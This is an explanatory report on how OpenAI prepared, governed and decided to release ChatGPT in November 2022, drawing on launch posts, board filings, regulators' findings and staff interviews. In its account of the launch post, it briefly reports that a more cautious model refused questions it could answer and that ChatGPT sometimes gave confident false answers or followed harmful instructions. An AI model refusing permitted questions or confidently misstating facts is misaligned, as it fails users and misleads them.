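# How OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT in November 2022, and who was consulted

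## OpenAI in November 2022: what it released and who could decide

ChatGPT is a conversational computer program that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released to the public on 30 November 2022. Anyone could sign up and use it for free. OpenAI called the launch a "research preview", its label for an early public release to gather feedback. More than a million people tried the program within five days, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a *Fortune* profile (Kahn, 2023).

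OpenAI had about 300 employees at the time. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as it briefly did a year later. Two of the board's members have testified that they learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media, according to court filings reported by GeekWire, a technology news site. In the same filings, Altman responded that the board had been talking about a chat product for months and that the release was a preview of existing technology.

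### From language model to chat assistant

A large language model is a program that predicts text by repeatedly working out which word is likely to come next and adding it to the passage. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, compared such models to a phone's auto-complete function on a much larger scale. Developers produce the raw model by pretraining, which means training a neural network on an enormous body of text until it predicts well. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, that text included a large part of the internet, all of Wikipedia and two big collections of books.

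A raw model will continue almost any text, so someone who types in a question may get an answer or several more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the internet. Kahn reported that OpenAI's staff found it tricky to get GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted, and ChatGPT grew out of their attempts to fix this.

The fix was two further stages of training, which OpenAI (2022) described in its launch post. In the fine-tuning stage, human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with training data from InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, and trained the new model to imitate the combined data.

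Next, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked some of the model's messages at random, had it generate several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which estimates how highly a person would rate an answer. It then used a standard learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, to adjust the chat model so that its answers scored higher. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

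The method rewards answers that raters prefer, even though these can be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that this stage of training had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding nonsense. It also attributed the program's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers.

The launch post illustrates what the dialogue training added by comparing how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a prompt about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's response accepted the premise and described Columbus as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's response stated that Columbus died in 1506, then treated the visit as a hypothetical.

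ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which had finished training in early 2022. Developers could already use related models in their own software through OpenAI's API, a paid programming interface. On the Monday of launch week, OpenAI announced another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reported that this model had also gone through RLHF.

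Altman's phrase "existing technology" is fair for the base model and the training method. OpenAI added training on dialogue and a free chat page for the general public. The release decision was therefore mostly about whether to offer the public a kind of model that paying developers already had.

### The nonprofit, the company and Microsoft

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Training large models cost far more than its founders had planned for, and in 2019 they set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. This was a limited partnership, OpenAI L.P., in which investors supplied capital and a "general partner" managed the business. The nonprofit controlled the company that served as general partner, and so kept control of the for-profit arm. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the annual filing that US charities make to the tax authority,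 states that the nonprofit "governs and oversees all activities through its board".

The partnership was a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining".

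Unlike directors of an ordinary company, each OpenAI director had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, which Altman summarised for the senators as safe artificial general intelligence that is broadly beneficial. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for the very capable systems it hopes to build. Altman wrote that the principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. He also told the senators that a majority of the board had to be independent and that independent directors held no equity.

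Altman had been chief executive since May 2019 and also sat on the board that supervised him. None of this establishes who had the authority to decide whether and when to release a system. A board that "oversees all activities" may want to hear about every launch, or it may leave launches to the chief executive and review the results a few times a year. Both arrangements are common.

Microsoft was by far OpenAI's largest investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, a deal that neither company made public until January 2023. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions". Microsoft's 85% share of the contributed capital amounted to a veto. The examples GeekWire gives are changes to the company's structure, payments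 to partners, and a merger or dissolution, which are matters of ownership and money rather than product launches.

### The nine directors

OpenAI reported nine voting directors at the end of 2022, six of them independent.

| Director | Main position | Status on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Executive |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president of OpenAI | Executive |
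| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | Executive |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Outside director |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn, venture capital investor | Outside director |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman from Texas | Outside director |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Outside director |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Outside director |
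| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company | Outside director |

The year-end list of directors very probably also holds for 30 November. The return lists nine directors for the whole of 2022, the same number as at year-end, so nobody seems to have left during the year. Nobody seems to have joined in December either, because the 2021 filing, on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page of the nonprofit's tax filings, lists the same people plus Holden Karnofsky, who was gone by 2022. The one uncertainty is Sutskever, whose 2021 title, "Research Dir.", could describe a job and not a board seat, but that would affect only the count of executives. Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis left during 2023, as Newsday reported, which is why accounts of Altman's dismissal that November describe a smaller board.

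The statement that "the board was not told" about ChatGPT cannot be literally true of all nine directors, because three of them were running OpenAI. Altman announced the launch himself. Brockman is named in the launch post's acknowledgements, and he later told Kahn he had doubted whether the release would work. The evidence for Sutskever is weaker because it rests on his position as chief scientist, but it is still hard to believe he didn't know. The complaint can only concern the six outside directors, who did not work at OpenAI. Two of those six, Toner and McCauley, testified that they had no notice.

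In its tax return, OpenAI reported that each outside director worked an average of three hours a week, with another three for McCauley at related organisations, compared with forty hours in total for each of the three executives. These are round figures, not precise records, but people who spend three hours a week on a company will know mostly what its managers choose to tell them. OpenAI also had no written whistleblower policy, which might have given employees a formal way to raise concerns without going through those managers. It wrote in the same return that it would adopt one as part of a governance update.

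Some of the outside directors still had financial ties to OpenAI. Hurd and Zilis each received $75,000 in 2022 from organisations related to the nonprofit, and Hoffman's charitable foundation had been an early investor in the for-profit arm.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), set up to review potentially risky models before release. It was separate from the nonprofit's board, where Microsoft had no seat, and it gave Microsoft a part in release decisions.

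Microsoft (2023) gave the fullest description of the DSB's processes, which it dated to 2021, in a paper on its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit. According to the paper, the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment", roughly its use in a product. Staff prepared detailed documents for the reviewers on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Where appropriate, these covered evaluations by outsiders and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of any product it built on the model.

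This is how Microsoft described the process to a government in October 2023. It may have been much looser a year earlier. Toner, who joined the board in late 2021, recalled in a video deposition that the DSB's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* trial report. If they improved during her two years on the board, the looser period plausibly includes the launch of ChatGPT.

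It is unclear whether the DSB's remit covered ChatGPT, since Microsoft wrote only that the companies had used the review for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". ChatGPT came from a family of models that developers were already using, so it might not have reached any new threshold of capability. But a public chatbot built on GPT-3.5 looks very much like a downstream deployment. Even a clear rule would not prove that a review took place, since Toner also testified about later releases that went out without the DSB's approval.

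### Iterative deployment and the research preview

OpenAI deliberately released systems early, a policy it called iterative deployment. Under this policy, it would release a model in stages, watch how people used it, and apply the lessons to the next one. Altman told the senators that OpenAI released new models "cautiously and gradually", with safeguards, to larger and larger groups of people.

Part of the reasoning is that a developer cannot foresee how people will use a general-purpose tool. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave Kahn two examples from GPT-3. The company did not foresee that writing software would become one of the model's most popular uses. It had also worried most about political disinformation, but the most common abuse was advertising spam. Murati also argued that society copes better with powerful AI if people encounter weaker versions first.

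Critics whom Kahn interviewed thought this was irresponsible, like handing out loaded guns to see whether anyone would fire them. A former employee told him that the stages were less careful than they looked. OpenAI had limited access to its image generator, DALL·E 2, for fear of misuse, but the former employee said it dropped the limits as soon as competitors released similar tools. OpenAI says it widened access only after careful testing had given it confidence in its safeguards.

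OpenAI had also launched DALL·E 2 as a research preview, in early 2022, but with restricted access at first. ChatGPT had a round of beta testers and then opened to anyone who wanted an account, so the label "research preview" did not in itself imply a small audience.

In other respects ChatGPT did look like an effort to collect feedback. OpenAI asked users to report harmful outputs, especially ones that came up in ordinary use, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. But the launch is hard to reconcile with Altman's "gradually larger groups of people", unless the earlier groups were the developers who had been using GPT-3 and its successors through the API. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have guessed about a tenth of the hype ChatGPT received.

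## The published record: OpenAI's launch announcement and regulators' findings

OpenAI announced ChatGPT in a blog post, "Introducing ChatGPT", and Altman posted a short thread about it on Twitter the same day. Both were written before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would become, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. Most of the other written evidence comes from regulators, who began asking in 2023 how OpenAI had prepared for the launch.

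### What OpenAI published on the day

Altman's thread presented ChatGPT as unfinished. He called it "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release", according to the text that Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced on the third anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. But he also predicted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal".

The post is longer and more technical. After describing the training method, OpenAI listed five limitations. Besides false answers and wordiness, it warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. ChatGPT also usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, and it would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. By the time VentureBeat covered the launch, one user had already found an example in ChatGPT's response to a request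 for a nonfiction-style story about the health benefits of crushed glass.

OpenAI also explained why the false answers were hard to fix. A model trained to be more cautious declined questions that it could have answered correctly. Training on examples written by people caused a different problem, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, but the person writing the example can rely only on their own knowledge. The model can therefore learn to give confident answers to questions it cannot answer.

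The post documents three safeguards:

- **Training.** OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". It gave no figures and named no test, so readers could not check this.
- **A content filter.** OpenAI ran its Moderation API, a separate program that flags unsafe text, to warn about or block some kinds of content. It expected the filter to miss some harmful material and to flag some harmless material.
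- **User reports.** People could report the filter's mistakes as well as bad answers. OpenAI wrote that the feedback contest was partly inspired by work on "bug bounties" for algorithmic harms, which reward outsiders for finding faults.

The third of these works only after release. OpenAI had decided to look for some faults in public, and said openly that it wanted to hear about problems it was "not already aware of".

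The program itself also carried warnings, according to OpenAI's statements in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which Italy's data protection authority fined the company. OpenAI said that from the first day a pop-up had warned users that answers could be wrong and that its trainers might review conversations, and had told them not to enter sensitive information. It said users could also ask its support staff to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI was defending itself, but the Garante seems to have accepted that the pop-up existed. It objected only that the pop-up was no substitute for a proper privacy policy.

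The post contains no system card, no test results and no account of red-teaming by people outside the company. OpenAI also did not state who approved the release or what requirements the model had to meet first. These omissions do not show that OpenAI skipped testing. The people who built ChatGPT have since described some, but there is no public document from November 2022 to check their memories against.

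The post on OpenAI's website now has a later note at the top. The company probably changed little else, since a sentence VentureBeat quoted at launch from the passage on the content filter matches the current text word for word.

### How this compares with DALL·E 2

OpenAI published a blog post for ChatGPT, but when it released DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it published a separate document on the system's risks and limitations that was effectively a system card. The document covered how people might misuse the image generator, how OpenAI had filtered the training data and restricted access, and the work of outside experts whom OpenAI had asked to look for problems.

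The Italian case allows further comparisons because OpenAI, trying to show the Garante how open it had been, listed what it had published about each of its models.

| System | Announced | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Blog post, technical paper, model card |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Technical paper, model card |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | Risks and limitations document |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Blog post, help pages, notices in the program |
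| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Blog post, technical report, system card |

A model card is a short description of a model's makeup, intended uses and limits. OpenAI was facing a large fine and had good reason to cite a similar document for ChatGPT if it had one, but the published decision mentions none. The decision also mentions no specific outside testing of ChatGPT before its launch. OpenAI told the Garante that expert red-teamers had tested its models, but the only specific exercise in the decision took place ahead of GPT-4's release. These omissions suggest that ChatGPT had neither a model card nor outside testing before launch, but they don't prove it, because parts of the decision are redacted and the list of publications came up in an argument about training data, not safety testing.

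OpenAI might have thought a new risk document was unnecessary for ChatGPT because developers already had similar models, whereas DALL·E 2 was a new kind of system for its customers. That explains the gap fairly well without assuming carelessness, but it leaves out the much larger and less expert group of people who would now be using such a model.

### Italy's order and its conditions

The Garante opened its investigation after a bug on 20 March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying customers. The bug concerned a paid service that did not exist in November 2022, so it is not evidence about the launch. But the investigation quickly grew to cover what OpenAI had put in place before it released ChatGPT to the public.

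On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It gave four reasons: OpenAI had not properly informed people that it was using their data, it had no apparent legal basis for using the data in training, ChatGPT produced false information about people, and there was no check on users' ages. *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers* (Zakrzewski, 2023) described the result as a temporary block on ChatGPT in Italy.

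On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. The company had to:

1. publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, addressed to non-users as well as users;
2. let non-users in Italy object to this use;
3. let them have false information about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, deleted;
4. show users the notice before they signed up;
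5. stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
6. give users an easy way to object to training on their conversations, if it chose legitimate interest;
7. ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors;
8. submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May, for use by the end of September;
9. run an information campaign in the Italian media, agreed with the Garante in advance.

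OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had dealt with the first seven, though it was still researching how to correct false information and had let teenagers use the service if they confirmed a parent's consent. The Garante allowed the service to resume, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported. This took seventeen days. Some of the measures were weak, since a child can type in a false date of birth, but they were evidently not difficult to introduce. The most likely reason ChatGPT launched without them is that nobody at OpenAI had made them a condition of launching.

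### The findings on legal basis and age checks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, such as consent, a contract or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest means that the organisation has a good reason to use the data, and that this reason outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The organisation must choose its ground before it starts using the data and be able to prove that it did.

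OpenAI could not prove this. The draft assessment it gave the Garante was dated 24 February 2023, and the separate paper weighing OpenAI's interests against the public's was undated. OpenAI later said it had finished the first draft of that paper on 24 February too. By its own account, OpenAI and its outside lawyers began work on these documents on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch.

The January date is the most useful fact in the Italian case for understanding the launch, because it is one of the few dated pieces of evidence about preparation and OpenAI itself supplied it. It suggests that OpenAI did not require a formal European privacy review before releasing ChatGPT. It does not show that the company launched without any legal advice. OpenAI had a privacy policy at launch, and told the Garante that this policy already named legitimate interest as the basis for improving the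 service.

OpenAI answered that it had not needed one. It said it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, a simple interface for trying its research, and had not planned or expected a major consumer service. The interface was only in English, and OpenAI was not targeting Italy. In its view, the GDPR began to apply once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and were using it as a service, and OpenAI then started on the paperwork. The company also pointed out that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had received no complaints or data requests during the four months in question.

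The Garante rejected this. The GDPR test is whether a company means to offer a service to people in the EU, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use program online where they could use it. It did not matter that they had "discovered" it themselves. OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success was no excuse either, because the duty to protect personal data does not depend on how many people use a service. The Garante classed the violations as seriously negligent but not deliberate.

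The Garante's argument is more convincing, at least as a matter of common sense, because a company that opens a website to the world has to expect visitors from any country, even if it expects few of them. OpenAI's defence is still informative about the decision to launch. OpenAI told a regulator, in a formal proceeding, that it had thought of ChatGPT as research and had prepared for it accordingly, which fits the wording of the post and of Altman's thread. But OpenAI stood to gain from this argument, so it adds less to the contemporary evidence than a disinterested account would.

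The facts about age checks were largely undisputed. OpenAI's terms barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission for other users under 18, but OpenAI checked neither condition when someone created an account. (The feedback contest was for adults only.) OpenAI replied that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, that it did not aim ChatGPT at children, and that its content filters protected users of every age. It had also provided an email address for reporting users under 13.

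OpenAI relied on its contract with users as the legal ground for running the service. Its own terms required a parent's agreement for teenagers, but OpenAI could not tell whether a parent had agreed, so the Garante found that it could not show these contracts were valid. The Garante dropped a further charge because the rule on children's digital consent applies only to companies that rely on consent. After the order, OpenAI hired an outside firm, Yoti, to verify ages in Italy by methods such as a selfie or a scan of an identity document.

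### The fine and the appeal

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023, and ordered a six-month information campaign. Of the fine, €9 million was for the legal basis, the age checks and the poor information given to the public, all issues that dated from the launch. Another €5.68 million was for running the earlier information campaign without the Garante's agreement, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 bug to the Garante.

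Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the Garante's English announcement that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". This goes further than the decision, in which the Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had *identified* a legal basis in time. The Garante left open whether legitimate interest was an adequate basis for training and passed that question to the Irish data protection authority.

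The Irish authority became involved because OpenAI had set up a European subsidiary in Ireland, which the authority recognised on 15 February 2024. Under the GDPR, a company based in the EU normally answers to the authority of the country where it is based for anything that affects several member states. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

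On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge held that the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024 but should have handed it to Ireland a few weeks later, because it had not yet reached a final decision. This settled the case, so the judge did not rule on OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, including its arguments about legal basis and age checks. Each side bore its own costs, partly because the questions were new. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed to the Court of Cassation.

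OpenAI therefore owes nothing under the decision, but the court neither confirmed that the company broke EU law at launch nor cleared it. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga also pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum, noted that the Garante had removed the decision from its website. The commentary questioned the size of the fine but called the findings themselves "difficult to contest on the merits".

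The annulment makes little difference to the history of the launch. The ruling was about which country's regulator was in charge, and the details about the missing age check and the January start on the legal paperwork come from OpenAI's own submissions.

### The FTC's questions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, came closer to asking how OpenAI decides on releases. In July 2023 it sent the company a 20-page civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that comes before any lawsuit, which The Washington Post obtained and published. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or security practices, or in deceptive practices about risks to consumers, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023).

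The document contained 49 requests, most of them about data, security and false statements about people. Two directly concern the launch. The FTC asked for the policies and procedures OpenAI followed before releasing any new product, including, as Zakrzewski reported, a list of the times it had held back a language model because of safety risks. The agency also asked for organisational charts, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. The answers would probably show whether OpenAI had a fixed release procedure in 2022, who ran it, and whether it had ever stopped a release.

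Altman replied on Twitter that it was "very disappointing" for the FTC's request to start with a leak. The National's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman disappointed by leak disclosing FTC's ChatGPT probe* (2023) also reported that he promised to work with the agency and said he was confident that OpenAI followed the law.

The outcome of the inquiry is unclear. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* that the FTC normally keeps such investigations secret, that many end without enforcement, and that the agency only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. Wayne (2025) requested the investigative file under the Freedom of Information Act that March, in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI (Federal Trade Commission)*, but described the investigation as one into anticompetitive practices. Without OpenAI's answers, the demand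 is evidence only of what the FTC wanted to know, so its request for a list of withheld models does not imply that there were any.

### Who the documents name

At the end of the launch post, OpenAI thanked 87 people by name, equal to more than a quarter of its staff at the time. Brockman is the only board member among them. Altman, Murati and Sutskever are missing, which shows that the list is weak evidence of who had authority. It credits people for their work, so someone who had helped train GPT-3.5 months earlier could easily be on it without having had any say in the release or even having known the date.

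The regulators' documents do not identify who decided to launch ChatGPT either. The GDPR places its duties on the organisation that decides how to use personal data, so the Garante had to establish what OpenAI did but not who at OpenAI chose to do it. Its decision mentions Murati only because she gave an Italian newspaper an interview in May 2023 as part of the information campaign. The Garante did not describe any meeting, vote or sign-off before 30 November, or any part played by the board. Altman wrote "today we launched ChatGPT", and the public documents do not specify whom he meant by "we".

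## The builders' accounts: how the model was judged ready

People who built or shipped ChatGPT began giving interviews about it in January 2023, when it was already famous. They agree on most of the story, including that OpenAI's staff expected little from the release, but differ on who made the final decision. None of them describes a formal approval procedure.

### From WebGPT to a chat assistant

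ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a language model searched the internet to answer questions, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT and had worked on WebGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that answering questions leads naturally to conversation, because people want to ask follow-ups and the model sometimes needs to ask for clarification. His team decided to make the next version conversational and built it on GPT-3.5.

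Google already had chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman considered them mostly for fun. They could play a character but were no help to a programmer rewriting code. His own team's model turned out to be good at that. The team also gave the model a web browser, but later put less emphasis on browsing because the model already contained so much knowledge.

Dialogue also made training easier. Schulman said that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is a vague task, both for a model and the people who write and rate examples. Most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so the chat model behaved more consistently. It was also better at recognising what it did not know.

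A separate effort to find a product started in the summer of 2022. Evan Morikawa, ChatGPT's first engineering manager, described it to Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI*. A few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Brockman and began trying out ideas. They had their own code repository and computing cluster so they could work like a small startup.

In *Nick Turley*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Lenny Rachitsky why OpenAI wanted a consumer product. Whenever OpenAI changed a model in the API, it broke its customers' apps, so it could not experiment quickly. It also heard users' complaints only through developers. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a group of volunteers held a hackathon to see what they could make with it. They built a meeting bot and a coding tool, among other things, but testers kept wanting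 to use these for something else. Brockman told Kahn that the specialised bots also failed because OpenAI lacked the right data to train them.

In the meantime OpenAI had nearly dropped the general chatbot. Schulman recalled that people "forgot about chat for a little while" because GPT-4 was so exciting. *Forbes* reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 and revived it in November, after the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company. The two accounts fit together, so there was probably a gap in work on the chatbot, and the "few months" of beta testing that Schulman has also described may not have been continuous.

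### The testers

OpenAI tested the chat model with friends and relatives of its staff. In April 2023, Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that there were "maybe 30 or 40" testers, who "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". In late 2024, The Verge reported that there were about 50, drawing on interviews with Turley and two researchers, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim. Turley emailed every tester every day. Fedus did not have exact figures but recalled that about a tenth of the testers used the program daily, which would be about five people. Kim said two testers, both startup founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

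In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman remembered a much higher figure, about 200 testers, and said OpenAI had to pay them to use the program. He may have been thinking of a different group, since nobody else mentions paying friends and family. If he meant the same group, Schulman's figure is more reliable, because Schulman gave his five months after the launch and Brockman spoke almost four years after it.

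The testers were lukewarm partly because they did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, Brockman told Kahn. Unlike a meeting bot, an empty chat box has no obvious use. But Fedus remembered the private beta more warmly in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history in *MIT Technology Review*, saying it had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy the program. Perhaps most testers quite liked it and a handful kept going back to it, and the importance of that handful was easier to see afterwards. The Verge reported that the team only later recognised the daily use as a promising sign.

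These recollections are about whether people wanted the product. They contain almost nothing about what the testers found wrong with it.

### GPT-4 or GPT-3.5

Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, that OpenAI originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. OpenAI's staff had got used to GPT-4 and no longer thought GPT-3.5 was very good, and many feared that nobody would care about a chatbot built on it. Kim and Fedus told The Verge that others wanted to wait for something more polished because they had seen other companies' bots fail. Facebook had just withdrawn one called Galactica, which had generated false research. OpenAI had also shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier that year, to almost no reaction.

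The builders have given several reasons for going ahead with GPT-3.5 anyway, besides the worries about competitors that journalists have reported. Altman said he had started to think that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would feel to the public like a machine passing the Turing test, a test of whether a computer can be mistaken for a person in conversation. He wanted to release the interface first, with the weaker model. Turley said the team wanted to learn what people would use an assistant for. It planned to launch before the holidays, come back to look at the data, and then wind the service down.

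Brockman's explanation has changed. In January 2023 he described the release to Kahn as almost a Hail Mary, a last attempt after the expert bots had failed. In 2026 he told Stratechery that he had wanted the serving infrastructure "battle-tested" before GPT-4 needed it. Both could be true, but a planned test is hard to describe as a Hail Mary. The earlier version is more believable, since he gave it within two months of the launch and it makes OpenAI look less far-sighted. Altman's reason also deserves some caution, because it fits OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment very neatly, he gave it more than two years later, and none of the four colleagues Heaven interviewed in early 2023 mentioned it.

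Accounts of who decided also differ. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Altman both pushed for an early release, and Schulman made the final call with two weeks of November left. Altman told Stratechery that most people were against releasing the GPT-3.5 version and that "finally I just said, 'Let's do it'". Turley told Rachitsky that the team had lost patience with its prototypes and that he had announced the team would ship in ten days, which it did.

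These accounts could all describe the same decision. Schulman, who led the research, may have settled the argument among the builders, after which Altman approved the release as chief executive and Turley set the pace. If so, the authority was Altman's, because Schulman was neither chief executive nor a director. But this is a guess, and each speaker remembered the part he or she had been closest to.

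Altman also recalled being "out on vacation or something" around Thanksgiving (24 November) and returning to find the team ready to launch that day or the next. This suggests that he had agreed to the release in principle and left the team to judge when the model was ready.

### The night before

The best-known story about the last hours before the launch comes from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, on a podcast that OpenAI (2025) produced. Chen said Sutskever asked the model "10 tough questions" the night before the launch. Chen recalled that Sutskever found "maybe only" five of the answers acceptable, so there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch.

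Chen hedged when he gave the score of five out of ten, and he was recalling two and a half years later how someone else had marked the test. He called it a "very famous story at OpenAI", which suggests that people had been retelling it for years. He did not say he was in the room, and his title in 2022 was member of technical staff. The interviewer, Andrew Mayne, was friendly with both guests, and wrote in *My interview with the team who made ChatGPT* that Chen and Turley "were fun to work with at OpenAI". Turley was sitting beside Chen and did not dispute the story. It is probably true in outline, but the exact score is less certain.

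Chen did not say what the questions were or whether Sutskever advised against launching. He told the story to show that people who work with a model every day stop noticing how impressive it is, and he described doubt about whether the world would respond to it. So the trial seems to have been about quality, and there is no sign that Sutskever was looking for dangerous answers. Ten questions were also too few to measure quality precisely. Even if they had been a random sample of what users would ask, five good answers would be consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 80%.

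The story bears on who was consulted because, if Chen is right, one director, Sutskever, tried the model before the public could. That is better evidence that he knew of the launch than his job title is. But he was also an executive, so it is not evidence of what the outside directors knew.

The name changed at about the same time. The team had planned to call the program "Chat with GPT-3.5", and Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that they simplified it to "ChatGPT" roughly the night before the launch. Altman remembers hearing the original name on his return and answering "Absolutely not". Turley did not say who objected, but the two men agree on the old name and nearly agree on the timing, so this is the best-supported event of the final day.

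The old name is also some evidence of what OpenAI thought it was releasing. Turley told Rachitsky that the team had tried to be "as nerdy as we could", because this was "a research demo, not a product". OpenAI made the same argument to the Italian regulator when it faced a fine, which might be a reason to discount it. But a company planning a mass-market product would be unlikely to have named it after a version number the public had never heard of.

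OpenAI staff had modest expectations for the launch. The day before, Brockman told staff he expected no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes, according to *The New York Times*, as cited in Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* repeats his remark to *Forbes* that "None of us were that enamored by it". In a company Slack poll, most employees guessed that between 10,000 and 50,000 people would use ChatGPT. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic, The Verge reported. The highest guess in a staff betting pool on first-week users was 100,000, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2023). These may have been two contests, or one that people remember differently.

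Unlike the others, Altman says he thought ChatGPT would do well, though nowhere near as well as it did. Mayne, who was at OpenAI then, recalled Altman telling the staff Christmas party a few weeks after the launch that the excitement would die down.

ChatGPT's condition at launch supports the builders' modest account of a surprise hit. That story is good publicity, and they have had every reason to polish it, but they were already telling it by January 2023. "Nothing was really set up to run a product," Turley said. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a way to see past conversations, even though the team expected users to want one. The service ran out of computing chips and database connections, and the login system became a bottleneck.

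### What counted as ready

Heaven's oral history is the best source on the standard the model had to meet. He interviewed Schulman, Fedus, Sandhini Agarwal (who worked on policy) and Jan Leike (who led the alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what users want). He asked directly what OpenAI had done to make sure ChatGPT was ready. The interviews appeared in March 2023, before regulators started asking questions and before anyone had complained in public about the board.

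He said the team had done nothing different from before, because it felt that the bar it had set for earlier models was sufficient. Agarwal said the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". GPT-3.5 was already in use, she said, and "we know that it's already safe enough". Schulman said that as long as ChatGPT was better than InstructGPT and other available models on factual accuracy and other safety issues, "it should be good to go".

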